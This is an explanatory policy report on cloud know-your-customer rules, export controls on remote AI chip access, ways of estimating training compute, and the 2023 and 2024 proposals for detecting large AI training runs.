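# Cloud know-your-customer rules, export enforcement and the detection of large AI training runs

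## Rented computing power and two reasons to monitor it

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud computing legally require companies that rent out computing power to verify who a customer is and who owns or controls it, both before and during service, much as banks do with account holders. The US Commerce Department proposed such rules for American cloud companies in January 2024. In November 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, brought into force a separate rule on remote access to AI chips. Both address the fact that a person can use a powerful chip for months without owning it or entering the country where it is located.

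People who work on AI governance are also interested in monitoring rented computing power because governments may one day agree on a training cap, an upper limit on the computing power anyone may use to train one model. Enforcing a cap would require detecting the training runs that exceeded it. Training a large model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Cloud companies charge for chips by the hour and keep accounts of who used them, so their records are an obvious place to look.

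### How a customer rents chips

To rent AI chips from a cloud provider, a customer opens an account, chooses a type and number of machines, and connects over the internet. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) defines it as a product that supplies processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources, on which the customer can run software that the provider has not fixed in advance. The customer typically controls the operating system and applications, while the provider manages the hardware. Some products split one physical machine among several customers, while bare-metal servers give one customer the whole machine.

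Renting computing power often involves more than a provider and a customer. A reseller holds an account with the provider and sells the capacity to its own customers. A data centre operator runs the building that houses the machines, including its power, cooling and network lines. A large company can do all of this itself, and the Commerce Department judged in 2024 that four large providers dominate the market. In other cases, one firm may run the building, another may own the servers and rent them out, and a third may resell the time.

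Each of these firms deals directly only with the next one along, which makes it hard to find out who is using the chips. If a laboratory rents through a reseller, the provider's account carries the reseller's name. If the laboratory rents through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name, even the reseller may not know whose work it is hosting. To identify the people behind an account, the 2024 proposal uses the concept of a beneficial owner, meaning an individual who exercises substantial control over a customer or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. The proposal does not define a data centre operator, although the 2026 rule depends on what such operators do with their chips.

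### Measuring a training run

The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers as computers store them. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. The two are easily confused, but they differ in the same way as the distance a car has covered and its speed.

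For example, Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, a widely used AI chip, lists a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers (each stored in 16 binary digits). According to a footnote, this figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputing hardware, lists the ordinary figure as 989.4 trillion, which is safer to use for training.

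Chips do not sustain their peak speed in practice, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the organisation fills in its database of AI models, puts typical utilisation at around 30 to 50 percent for large runs spread over many chips. Total FLOP then follows from four numbers:

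**total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time in seconds**

One H100 running for one hour at 40 percent utilisation performs 989.4 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600 operations, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. A customer who rents 1,000 of them for 30 days gets 720,000 chip-hours, enough for about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Renting 10,000 chips for three days gives the same total.

This figure is uncertain partly because utilisation is unknown. The run in the example came to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP if utilisation was 30 percent, and 1.3 × 10^24 if it was 50 percent. The number format is a larger unknown. The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a customer who trained in the shorter format could get up to twice as many operations from the same rental, with no difference on the invoice. Epoch AI met this problem with ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model. OpenAI had disclosed that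 one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, or 2,500 days of work on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, because a large company was doing the training in 2020, and 30 percent utilisation, and arrived at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. It calls an estimate "confident" when utilisation is the only guess, meaning the estimate has a 90 percent chance of being right to within a factor of three. That is accurate enough to tell a small run from a very large one, but it may not show whether a run close to a legal limit is above or below it.

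When it has the information, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations from the model's design. For the common type of language model, total FLOP is about 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are pieces of words. The six comes from two operations per parameter when the model processes a token, and four more when the training program works out how to correct the parameters. A model with 17 billion parameters, trained once through 10 trillion tokens, takes about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the rental above. But this method requires details of the model and its data, which a customer has good reason to keep private. An outsider with only a rental record has to work from chip-hours and assume that they all went to one training run, which the record alone cannot establish.

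Export regulations use another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. For the H100, that is 989.4 × 16, or about 15,830. The 8-bit speed gives the same result because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The H200, a later chip with the same processing speed and more memory, has a TPP of 15,840 according to Reuters' *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, compared with 12,032 for the Ascend 910C from the Chinese company Huawei. Officials use TPP figures as cut-offs. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed case-by-case licensing of sales to China for certain chips with a TPP below 21,000, including the H200.

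The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations calculate the TPP of a group of chips by adding up the TPP of each one. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million, whether a customer rents them for four hours or a year. At 40 percent utilisation, they perform about 6 × 10^21 FLOP in four hours and about 1.2 × 10^25 in a year, some two thousand times as many. A training cap would limit the amount of computation performed, which can't be calculated from TPP without knowing how long the chips were used, because TPP measures only the capacity available.

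### Why renting fell outside export controls

US export controls developed around goods, software and technical know-how that cross a border. In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how the Export Administration Regulations applied to "grid" and "cloud" computing, then fairly new businesses. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion the following January that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology. The provider was also not the exporter of the results a user computed and transferred home, because the user received the main benefit from them. Since the service was outside the regulations, the provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

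BIS attached some exceptions. A provider that sends controlled software or non-public manuals to a customer is exporting them. Americans also need a licence for any service they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability that the service will do so. Treasury sanctions might also require a licence. But the company had told BIS that a provider cannot see what application a customer is running. If so, a duty that depended on the provider's knowledge would seldom have arisen.

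The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the same reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned customers abroad who used a program on an American server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software because the program stayed on the server while only the customer's data and the results travelled. This opinion is often cited alongside the one from 2009 as settling the status of rented chips, though rented chips were not its subject. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), cautions that BIS's cloud opinions each answer a particular set of facts and were never meant as a comprehensive code.

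The 2009 facts were indeed quite different from present practice. The company had described customers who stored data or ran pre-determined programs on a shifting pool of machines. Among other things, it asked about computers that BIS had allowed abroad on condition that nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, did not use them, even remotely. BIS replied that this condition did not apply where nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. That answer is sensible for a shared pool, but it fits much less well when a customer has a thousand identifiable AI servers to itself for months.

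The opinions mattered little strategically until October 2022, when BIS began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could no longer import the chips, but according to Latham & Watkins, they could generally still use them remotely if the chips were in the United States or in another country that could receive them without a licence. Members of Congress came to call this the cloud loophole. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would give BIS explicit power over remote access.

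Lawyers broadly agree about what the law allowed before November 2026. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. But BIS made several statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements along with its new rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes those statements as "contestable".

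### Who the customer is, and how large the run is

People want records of rented computing power for two reasons, to enforce export controls and to guard against malicious foreign users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop anyone from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. To enforce it, officials have to learn who the customer is, where its parent company has its headquarters, and whether the law bars the customer from the chips. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) describes a proposal aimed at foreign hackers and other malicious users of American clouds, including those who might train large AI models there. That proposal also started from the customer's identity, and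 it exempted any account whose holder and beneficial owners were all American.

The other reason for monitoring is to detect training runs above a cap. The inspector has to learn how many FLOP went into a model, and the cap would apply to friends and rivals alike. If a company headquartered in Beijing rents 1,000 H100s for an afternoon to answer its chatbot users' questions, an export official may care a great deal, but the inspector would not, because no model is being trained. The inspector would instead be looking for cases such as an American company spending half a year training the world's largest model in an American data centre, which would not concern the export official.

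Inspectors might even be able to check a cap without customer records. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a prototype that estimates the FLOP of a training run from readings such as a chip's power draw. It is meant to let inspectors verify the total without seeing the developer's code or data, even if the developer has altered the training to mislead them. The prototype is little more than a test of the idea, because the Jetson is a small single-board computer, far smaller than a cluster of thousands of chips.

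Identity still matters for enforcing a cap, because a developer who wanted to hide a large run could divide it among several accounts or providers, each with a modest number of chip-hours. To add the pieces together, an inspector would have to know that the accounts belonged to the same people, which customer identification is meant to establish. The two reasons for monitoring therefore overlap only partly. An inspector would need both kinds of record, because a verified name alone does not show the size of a run, and the chip-hours under a false name may be only a fraction of one. It remains unclear whether the files companies compile to catch barred customers could also reveal a training run over an agreed limit, and which runs would never appear in them.

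## The 2023 proposal to apply bank identity checks to AI computing

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a single scheme for both export control and oversight of advanced AI. Janet Egan was then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. Others had already suggested identity checks. A 2021 executive order had required the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their customers to combat hacking, and Microsoft had called for know-your-customer checks on users of advanced AI computing in 2023. Egan and Heim worked out which customers a provider should check, what it should ask them and when it should alert the government, and later writers on AI governance have built on their design.

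### How the scheme would work

The scheme would apply only to the largest customers. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold in total FLOP, starting at roughly the amount used to train the largest models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train and expected the threshold to capture only a handful of models. They were also worried about some much smaller models, including ones that could help design chemical weapons, but left those to other safeguards because checking every customer would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They chose total FLOP because providers can calculate it from their bills without looking at a customer's code or data.

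Officials would revise the threshold regularly. It might have to come down if better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation, and it could go up if society became better at coping with such models.

Egan and Heim list as a limitation of their scheme, in an appendix, that nobody knows in advance exactly how much computation a customer will use. They proposed that providers keep a running count, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. They expected this to be rare, because orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team and most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more.

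The running count measures a customer's computation, which can be much more than any one model uses. Egan and Heim note that developers run many experiments while developing a model, so their total use may be two to four times that of the final training run. A customer could therefore reach the threshold when its largest run was only a quarter to a half of the threshold. This does little harm if the only consequence is an identity check, but it would matter a great deal if the threshold were a legal limit on training.

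A company would supply its registration papers, the names of its directors, and the nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner. The provider would compare these with government registries and ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer planned to sublet any of it. It would then watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, such as activity that looked like training by a customer that had said it would only run a finished model.

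Providers would report customers who matched the government's "high-risk" profile. A customer might match because it was on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to special licensing requirements, or because its directors had ties to a country of concern. Money of unclear origin could also count, as could a request for significantly more computing power than the leading models had needed. This last criterion is the most relevant to a training cap because it concerns the size of the run. But crossing the threshold would not in itself lead to a report. An American company training a model of a size typical of leading laboratories would go through an identity check, and the government might never hear of the run.

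Egan and Heim wanted providers to share customer information so that a customer could not avoid detection by renting a little computing from each. Competition law might forbid rivals to exchange this data, so they asked the government for guidance. They also pointed to private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, with the power to fine providers and order them to cut customers off.

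### The case against a ban on Chinese customers

In July 2023 Representative Jeff Jackson introduced a bill to stop American support for the remote use of export-controlled chips in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban and recommended requiring a licence only for organisations on the Entity List, and only for computing power above the threshold. They also recommended monitoring to determine whether stricter rules were needed.

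Egan and Heim mainly argue that renting out chips gives the United States more control than selling them. Once a chip has reached China, the United States cannot recall it or control what its owner does with it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A rented chip stays with the provider, who records how long each customer uses it and can end the rental at any time. The government could therefore allow small uses, stop large ones and change its mind later. Egan and Heim also feared that under a ban, American cloud companies would lose business and Chinese developers would turn to non-American providers or to chips made in China.

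Egan has since repeated the point about chips that leave the country. By January 2026 she was at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to CNAS's *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026), she told an interviewer that preventing military use of advanced chips was "virtually impossible".

The advantages of renting have been harder to secure, because a provider's usage records help the government only if the provider knows who the customer is and passes the information on. In a June 2026 commentary, CNAS (2026) pointed out that cloud providers still had no binding duty to do either. Providers probably knew something about their largest customers, but CNAS considered this informal knowledge insufficient.

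Chinese companies can also rent computing power in countries where American officials have less visibility. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It thinks they most likely prefer other countries because Washington has more legal and practical ways to gather intelligence within the United States. If so, they went abroad partly to avoid the visibility that Egan and Heim hoped to preserve.

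Cutting off a customer stops further computation, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained and downloaded. To stop a forbidden run, the provider would have to recognise it before it finished.

### What happened when banks had to report

The Bank Secrecy Act has required US banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 since 1972. Banks must also identify their customers and the customers' beneficial owners, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim took most of their proposed requirements from this system and also described its failures.

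For more than a decade regulators did not enforce the reporting duty, and few banks took it seriously. Then in February 1985 the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.2 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks. It paid a $500,000 fine, a record at the time according to the Los Angeles Times' *Capitol Hill Probers Still Zero in on Bank of Boston*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Boston bank says it misread law that led to record-setting fine* reported that the bank blamed a "systems failure" and denied any link to organised crime.

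The fine was only about 0.04 percent of the unreported sum, yet banks responded at once. The tax authority received 68,218 reports in January 1985, and a year later it was receiving more than 270,000 a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986). The Bank of Boston case may not explain the whole increase, because larger penalties soon followed. Crocker National Bank paid $2.25 million in August 1985, and Bank of America later paid $4.75 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B of A Fined $4.75 Million for Not Reporting Cash Dealings*. Egan and Heim concluded that regulators of cloud companies should show early that they are willing to impose serious fines.

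The government struggled to use the reports that banks sent. *Bank Secrecy Act*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the tax authority had a major backlog of reports between January 1985 and March 1986. The volume is still a problem. Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent of them through the main government portal, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024).

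Investigators find the reports useful once they have a suspect. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, the main subject appeared in cash reports in nearly 67 percent of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025, but only 11.7 percent of investigations began with a bank filing of any kind. Cloud records might likewise be better for confirming a suspicion about a known developer than for revealing a training run nobody suspected, although officials would have far fewer cloud records to read than bank reports.

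One reason banks file so many reports is that the $10,000 threshold has never changed. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and lawmakers from both parties were still pressing the Treasury to raise it in July 2026 (Roland 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). A fixed threshold for AI training would go out of date much faster. Egan and Heim expected the computation used in large training runs to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, it would grow sevenfold in about one and a half to three years, while prices took half a century to rise that much.

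#### Structuring and shell companies

Customers who wanted to avoid the cash reports began splitting their transactions, a practice known as structuring. Someone with $27,000 in cash could deposit $9,000 at each of three banks, and no bank would have to file a report. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to split large training runs in the same way.

Congress made structuring a crime in October 1986, according to the Department of Justice's *Structuring*, not in the PATRIOT Act of 2001, as the 2023 proposal states. Before then, courts in several parts of the country had not considered it a crime, because the law required banks to report large transactions but did not forbid customers to split them up. In 1987 the Treasury required banks to add together a day's transactions when they knew that the same person was behind them. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that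 prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement the same year.

Egan and Heim proposed making cloud providers responsible for noticing when one customer poses as several, but they did not recommend making it an offence for a customer to split a training run to avoid being reported. A reporting duty for cloud companies would therefore leave the same gap that bank reporting rules had until 1986, when Congress made it illegal to split transactions to evade them.

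Shell companies, which can conceal who owns a business, present a similar difficulty. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register would help, because from January 2024 companies registered in the United States would have to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. The Treasury largely abandoned the register in March 2025, when it exempted more than 99 percent of the entities required to report, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The exemption became permanent in August 2026, and officials will delete what US persons had already reported (Treasury Department, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

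Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. But a foreign laboratory can set up an American company to rent chips, and that company does not have to report its owners. The cloud provider would have to rely on the customer's documents and its own research. The American Bankers Association has protested that banks cannot carry the burden of identifying owners alone, and banks have decades more experience with this work than cloud companies.

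### Where computing differs from cash

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a proposal for worldwide controls on AI training, describes KYC for computing as "a natural extension of its success in finance". KYC's results in banking are more mixed than that suggests, and computing differs from cash in ways that make the checks easier in some respects and harder in others.

US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, largely because they have so many customers to check. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to cost little by comparison because it would affect only a few very large providers and a few customers who spend tens of millions of dollars each. A provider could afford to investigate each of these customers thoroughly, which no bank could do for everyone who deposits $10,000.

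A bank teller can count $10,000 exactly, but a cloud provider can only estimate FLOP and cannot easily tell what the operations were for. Egan and Heim give this measurement problem as the other main limitation in their appendix, and they settled for using chip-hours to prompt further questions to the customer.

Unlike most bank customers, the largest AI developers can also do without the intermediary. Companies such as Google train models in their own data centres, where no separate provider checks the customer. Egan and Heim said that their scheme could be extended to such companies but left the details to further research. Banks also work under international standards set by the Financial Action Task Force, while cloud computing has no equivalent body.

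### How the authors revised the scheme

Five months later, Heim and Egan returned to the subject with six co-authors in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The paper recommended explicitly extending the checks to American developers of the most advanced models. For companies that own their data centres, where developer and provider share an interest in false reports, it suggested protecting whistleblowers and having the regulator inspect directly.

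The proposal makes more cautious claims about verifying identity. Customers can fake much of the personal information that providers collect, and AI tools may make convincing false documents easier to produce. But customers can hardly alter the billing records that show which chips they rented and for how long. A provider may therefore have accurate records of a large rental without knowing who the customer really is.

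The 2023 scheme counted total FLOP, which a developer can keep low at each provider by moving from one to the next. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted providers to look at the speed of the rented cluster as well. Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a developer wants to use 3 × 10^25, which takes 10,000 H100s about 88 days at 40 percent utilisation. The developer could rent 10,000 chips from one provider for 29 days, save the partly trained model, and continue with a second provider and then a third. Each provider would record about 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold, but would also see 10,000 chips working at once.

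Measuring speed works less well if the developer uses all three providers at the same time. Each then supplies about 3,300 chips for 88 days, so both the speed and the total look modest. The providers would have to pool their information to recognise the run.

Heim and colleagues thought that a well-chosen threshold would deter most such attempts. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so if the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it everywhere. Few companies can supply chips on that scale. But this reasoning applies only to a developer attempting a large leap. A run that exceeds the threshold by half, as in the example, can be split between two providers and stay below the threshold at each.

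Splitting a run was also technically difficult in 2023, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data, and connections between data centres are much slower than those inside one. It has since become easier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes training methods that often reduce this exchange by a factor of up to 500. In one project, INTELLECT-1, machines on different continents trained a model of about 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections and synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Models trained this way performed worse than others of similar size. Kryś, Sharma and Egan were unsure how likely anyone was to use such methods for evasion, but they concluded that structuring had become significantly more feasible and that work on KYC schemes was not keeping pace.

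Some critics doubt that any such scheme can work. One of them, Mueller, argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over all distributed computing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey of the field. Kryś and colleagues are less doubtful. The new methods reduce the communication between chips but not the number of operations that training takes. A developer who splits a run among cloud companies must still rent about as many chip-hours in total, and each company will have a billing record for its share.

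## The 2024 Commerce proposal: customer identification and training-run reports

The Commerce Department published a proposal for checking cloud customers on 29 January 2024. It began as a response to hacking, and because a hacker may need only a handful of rented servers, providers would check every foreign customer, even one on a free trial. Egan and Heim, who were concerned with advanced AI, had wanted providers to check only a few very large customers. The duty to report large training runs was added late and came from an executive order that President Biden signed three months before the proposal was published.

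### From hacking to AI training

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The order, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), describes foreign hackers who work from rented American servers. By the time investigators can obtain records through the courts, the hackers have moved to other servers and destroyed the evidence. Foreign resellers make them even harder to trace. The order therefore directed the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records about them. In *Statement National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (2021), the White House presented this as closing a "longstanding, critical, security loophole". Members of Congress later complained about a different cloud loophole, and Order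 13984 does not mention AI.

The department asked for public comments in September 2021 and received 21, but it had not proposed a rule when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, in October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the department 90 days to propose that cloud providers report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with hacking, and 180 days to propose that foreign resellers verify their own customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security put all of this into one document, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

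Both sets of cloud provisions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks declared in 2015. That helps explain why the proposal covers only foreign customers and why it defines a worrying AI model by its usefulness to hackers. For reports from American developers, President Biden relied instead on the Defense Production Act. President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, but the Federal Register (2026) still lists Order 13984 among the emergency's measures. A March 2025 version of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted.

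### Who would have to check whom

The duties would fall on providers that are "US persons". A US person is a US citizen or permanent resident, an organisation formed under US law (including its foreign branches), or anyone located in the United States. Everyone else is a foreign person, including those in allied countries. American resellers count as providers too, although a company that only resells may adopt its supplier's identification program.

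Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies do not count as providers. Commenters had argued in 2021 that including them would go beyond Order 13984, and the department agreed in the proposal's preamble. An American company's Irish subsidiary selling computing power in Dublin would not have to check its customers, but the company's own Dublin branch would. A subsidiary that held an account with its parent and resold the capacity might still come under the rule, because it would fit the definition of a foreign reseller, but the department did not discuss that case.

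An account would be exempt from the rule only if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, so a foreign founder could not avoid the checks simply by registering a company in Delaware. But only individuals can be beneficial owners. If a foreign company with thousands of small shareholders set up an American subsidiary, and no individual owned the necessary 25 percent, the provider would have to decide who exercised "substantial control" over the subsidiary. The department did not define that phrase and asked the public what it should mean.

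The department would regulate foreign resellers through their American suppliers. A provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller had an identification program that met the same standard. The provider would have to give the department a copy of that program within ten days of a request. If the provider received evidence that the reseller was not following the program, it would have to take steps to close the account, and it would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem. The provider would thus be policing the records of a foreign company that may have its own reasons to keep customers' names private.

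### What a provider would collect and keep

Each provider would write down its procedures in a customer identification program, the document at the centre of the proposal. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would obtain:

- the customer's legal name, its address and the places from which it will use the service;
- for a company, the jurisdiction in which it exists and the names of its beneficial owners;
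- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet (IP) addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

Order 13984 had also listed a national identification number. The department dropped this item after commenters persuaded it that checking the numbers would be too burdensome and that providers could verify identity without them. The proposal also would not require providers to ask customers at sign-up what they want the computing power for, as Egan and Heim's scheme would.

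The provider must be able to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who each foreign customer and beneficial owner is. It may use documents, other methods or both, depending on the risks of its business. If a customer claims to be American, the provider must use reasonable diligence to check. The clauses are less clear about timing, because they require verification before the account opens but also require each program to set the terms on which a customer may use an account while the provider is still trying to verify the customer's identity. The department asked commenters whether it should allow such early access.

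Providers would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. The records would stay with the provider, and officials would obtain them through law enforcement requests. Each year, the provider would send the department a certification describing how it verifies customers and how it detects hacking and large training runs. The certification would also give the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers, and the number of foreign accounts whose holders the provider could not verify, with a plan for each. It would not include a list of customers. A new provider would have to file its first certification before opening an account for any foreign customer. The department could also assess a provider's compliance and request an audit.

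Officials looking for a developer who had split a training run among several clouds would therefore have no central file to search. Providers could exchange information about threats and good security practice, but they would have no duty to compare customer lists, which Egan and Heim had hoped they would do. The access logs might still help an investigator who already had a suspect, since the same IP addresses and payment details could appear at several companies.

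### Exemptions and special measures

A provider could ask the Commerce Secretary to exempt it from the identification program if it had a good system for preventing abuse of its services. The system would have to check for and respond to "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. Before deciding, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the heads of two other agencies, and consider whether the provider helped law enforcement and collaborated with other companies. The Secretary could also exempt a particular foreign reseller or a type of account, and could revoke an exemption at any time.

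A provider exempted for its excellent defences against hackers would still have to report a foreign customer's large training run and name the customer's ultimate beneficial owner, even though it would no longer have to collect or verify that information when the customer signed up. The exemption makes sense for hacking, because a provider may catch an attack from an account's behaviour without knowing who holds the account. It is poorly suited to training runs, because training a large model does not resemble an attack.

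The proposal would also let the Secretary restrict customers through two "special measures". The first applies to a foreign country where a significant number of people resell American cloud services that hackers use, or obtain the services directly for hacking. The Secretary could prohibit accounts for people in that country or attach conditions to them. The second applies to a foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Before acting, the Secretary would have to weigh factors including the harm to legitimate business and to the competitiveness of American providers. A measure would last up to 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

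The proposal is unclear about when a special measure would take effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its commentary that this would happen 30 days after publication. One clause imposes the measure as soon as the Secretary issues the decision, while another gives providers at least 180 days from that decision before they have to act. The 180-day clause may be a drafting error, because Order 13984 counted its 180 days from the final regulations. If it is not an error, a customer could finish a training run of three or four months before the provider had to cut it off.

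The department could take either measure only if it found that the person or country was involved in "malicious cyber-enabled activities", meaning attempts to compromise computer systems or the information on them. Training a large model would not be sufficient grounds by itself. After a compliance assessment, the department could recommend that a provider reduce the risk of foreign customers training such models. It could also review a transaction under separate rules on technology supply chains, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says allow the Secretary to prohibit transactions that pose an undue risk to the United States. The proposal does not set a limit on training or require customers to wait for approval.

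### What would trigger a training-run report

A provider would have to report when it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction, meaning one by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that results or *could* result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in hacking. A transaction may be covered when it is still only a proposal. The department gave four examples:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a large enough model on an American provider's machines.
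- An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model.
- An American company is training a smaller model for a foreign customer, and changes during training give it reason to believe that the model will qualify after all.
- An American company trains a qualifying model for a foreign customer on machines in a building that belongs to a third firm. The company doing the training has to report it, and the owner of the building does not.

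"Knowledge" has the same meaning as in the export regulations. It covers both certainty and awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer such awareness if a provider consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. For example, a provider could not tell its staff to stop reading a customer's emails about training and then claim it didn't know. In its commentary, the department went a little further and said it would be a violation not to report a transaction that a provider "knows or should know" might qualify.

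A provider's certification must describe its procedures and tools for detecting large training runs, but the clauses set no standard for how good these must be and do not require the provider to inspect what its customers run. The department asked commenters which warning signs, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer is training such a model. Without that presumption, detection would depend heavily on what the customer chose to tell the provider's sales staff.

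An American subsidiary that trains a model for its foreign parent does so "on behalf of a foreign person", so the transaction appears to be covered. But another clause exempts an account from all the scheme's other regulations, including the training-run report, once the provider has verified that the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. The two clauses would conflict if the subsidiary's only beneficial owner were an American chief executive, and the proposal does not specify which one prevails.

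### What counts as a large model

The proposal defines a large AI model as one that either meets the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or has other "technical parameters of concern", and that also has capabilities that could aid hacking, such as finding software vulnerabilities, or related activities, such as spreading disinformation. A dual-use foundation model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and performs well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control through deception.

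A provider cannot apply most of this definition before training starts, because nobody knows for certain what an unfinished model will be able to do. The department therefore proposed that a model would automatically meet the definition if it satisfied technical conditions that the department would publish separately, in interpretive rules in the Federal Register. These conditions might include the amount of computing power used in training, but the proposal sets no computing threshold. The department could change the conditions without rewriting the regulation.

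The proposal defined "training" broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. This would include adapting a finished model to new data as well as building one from scratch. But the department's only example of a technical condition was the computing power used to "pre-train" a model, which is the first and usually the longest stage. A large amount of later training might not count towards the total, depending on how officials wrote the conditions.

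### The interim threshold, converted into chips

President Biden's order set a threshold to apply until the department chose its own. Under this test, published in the Federal Register, a cloud customer's model qualifies only if training it requires more than 10^26 operations and takes place on a cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. The cluster's machines must be in a single data centre, connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second. Integer and floating-point operations both count, so a developer could not avoid the test by switching from one to the other.

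A training run of 10^26 operations was very large in 2023. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* calculates that it is about 318 times what OpenAI needed for GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. The law firm also cites a *Time* report in which an administration official said the threshold was meant to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones.

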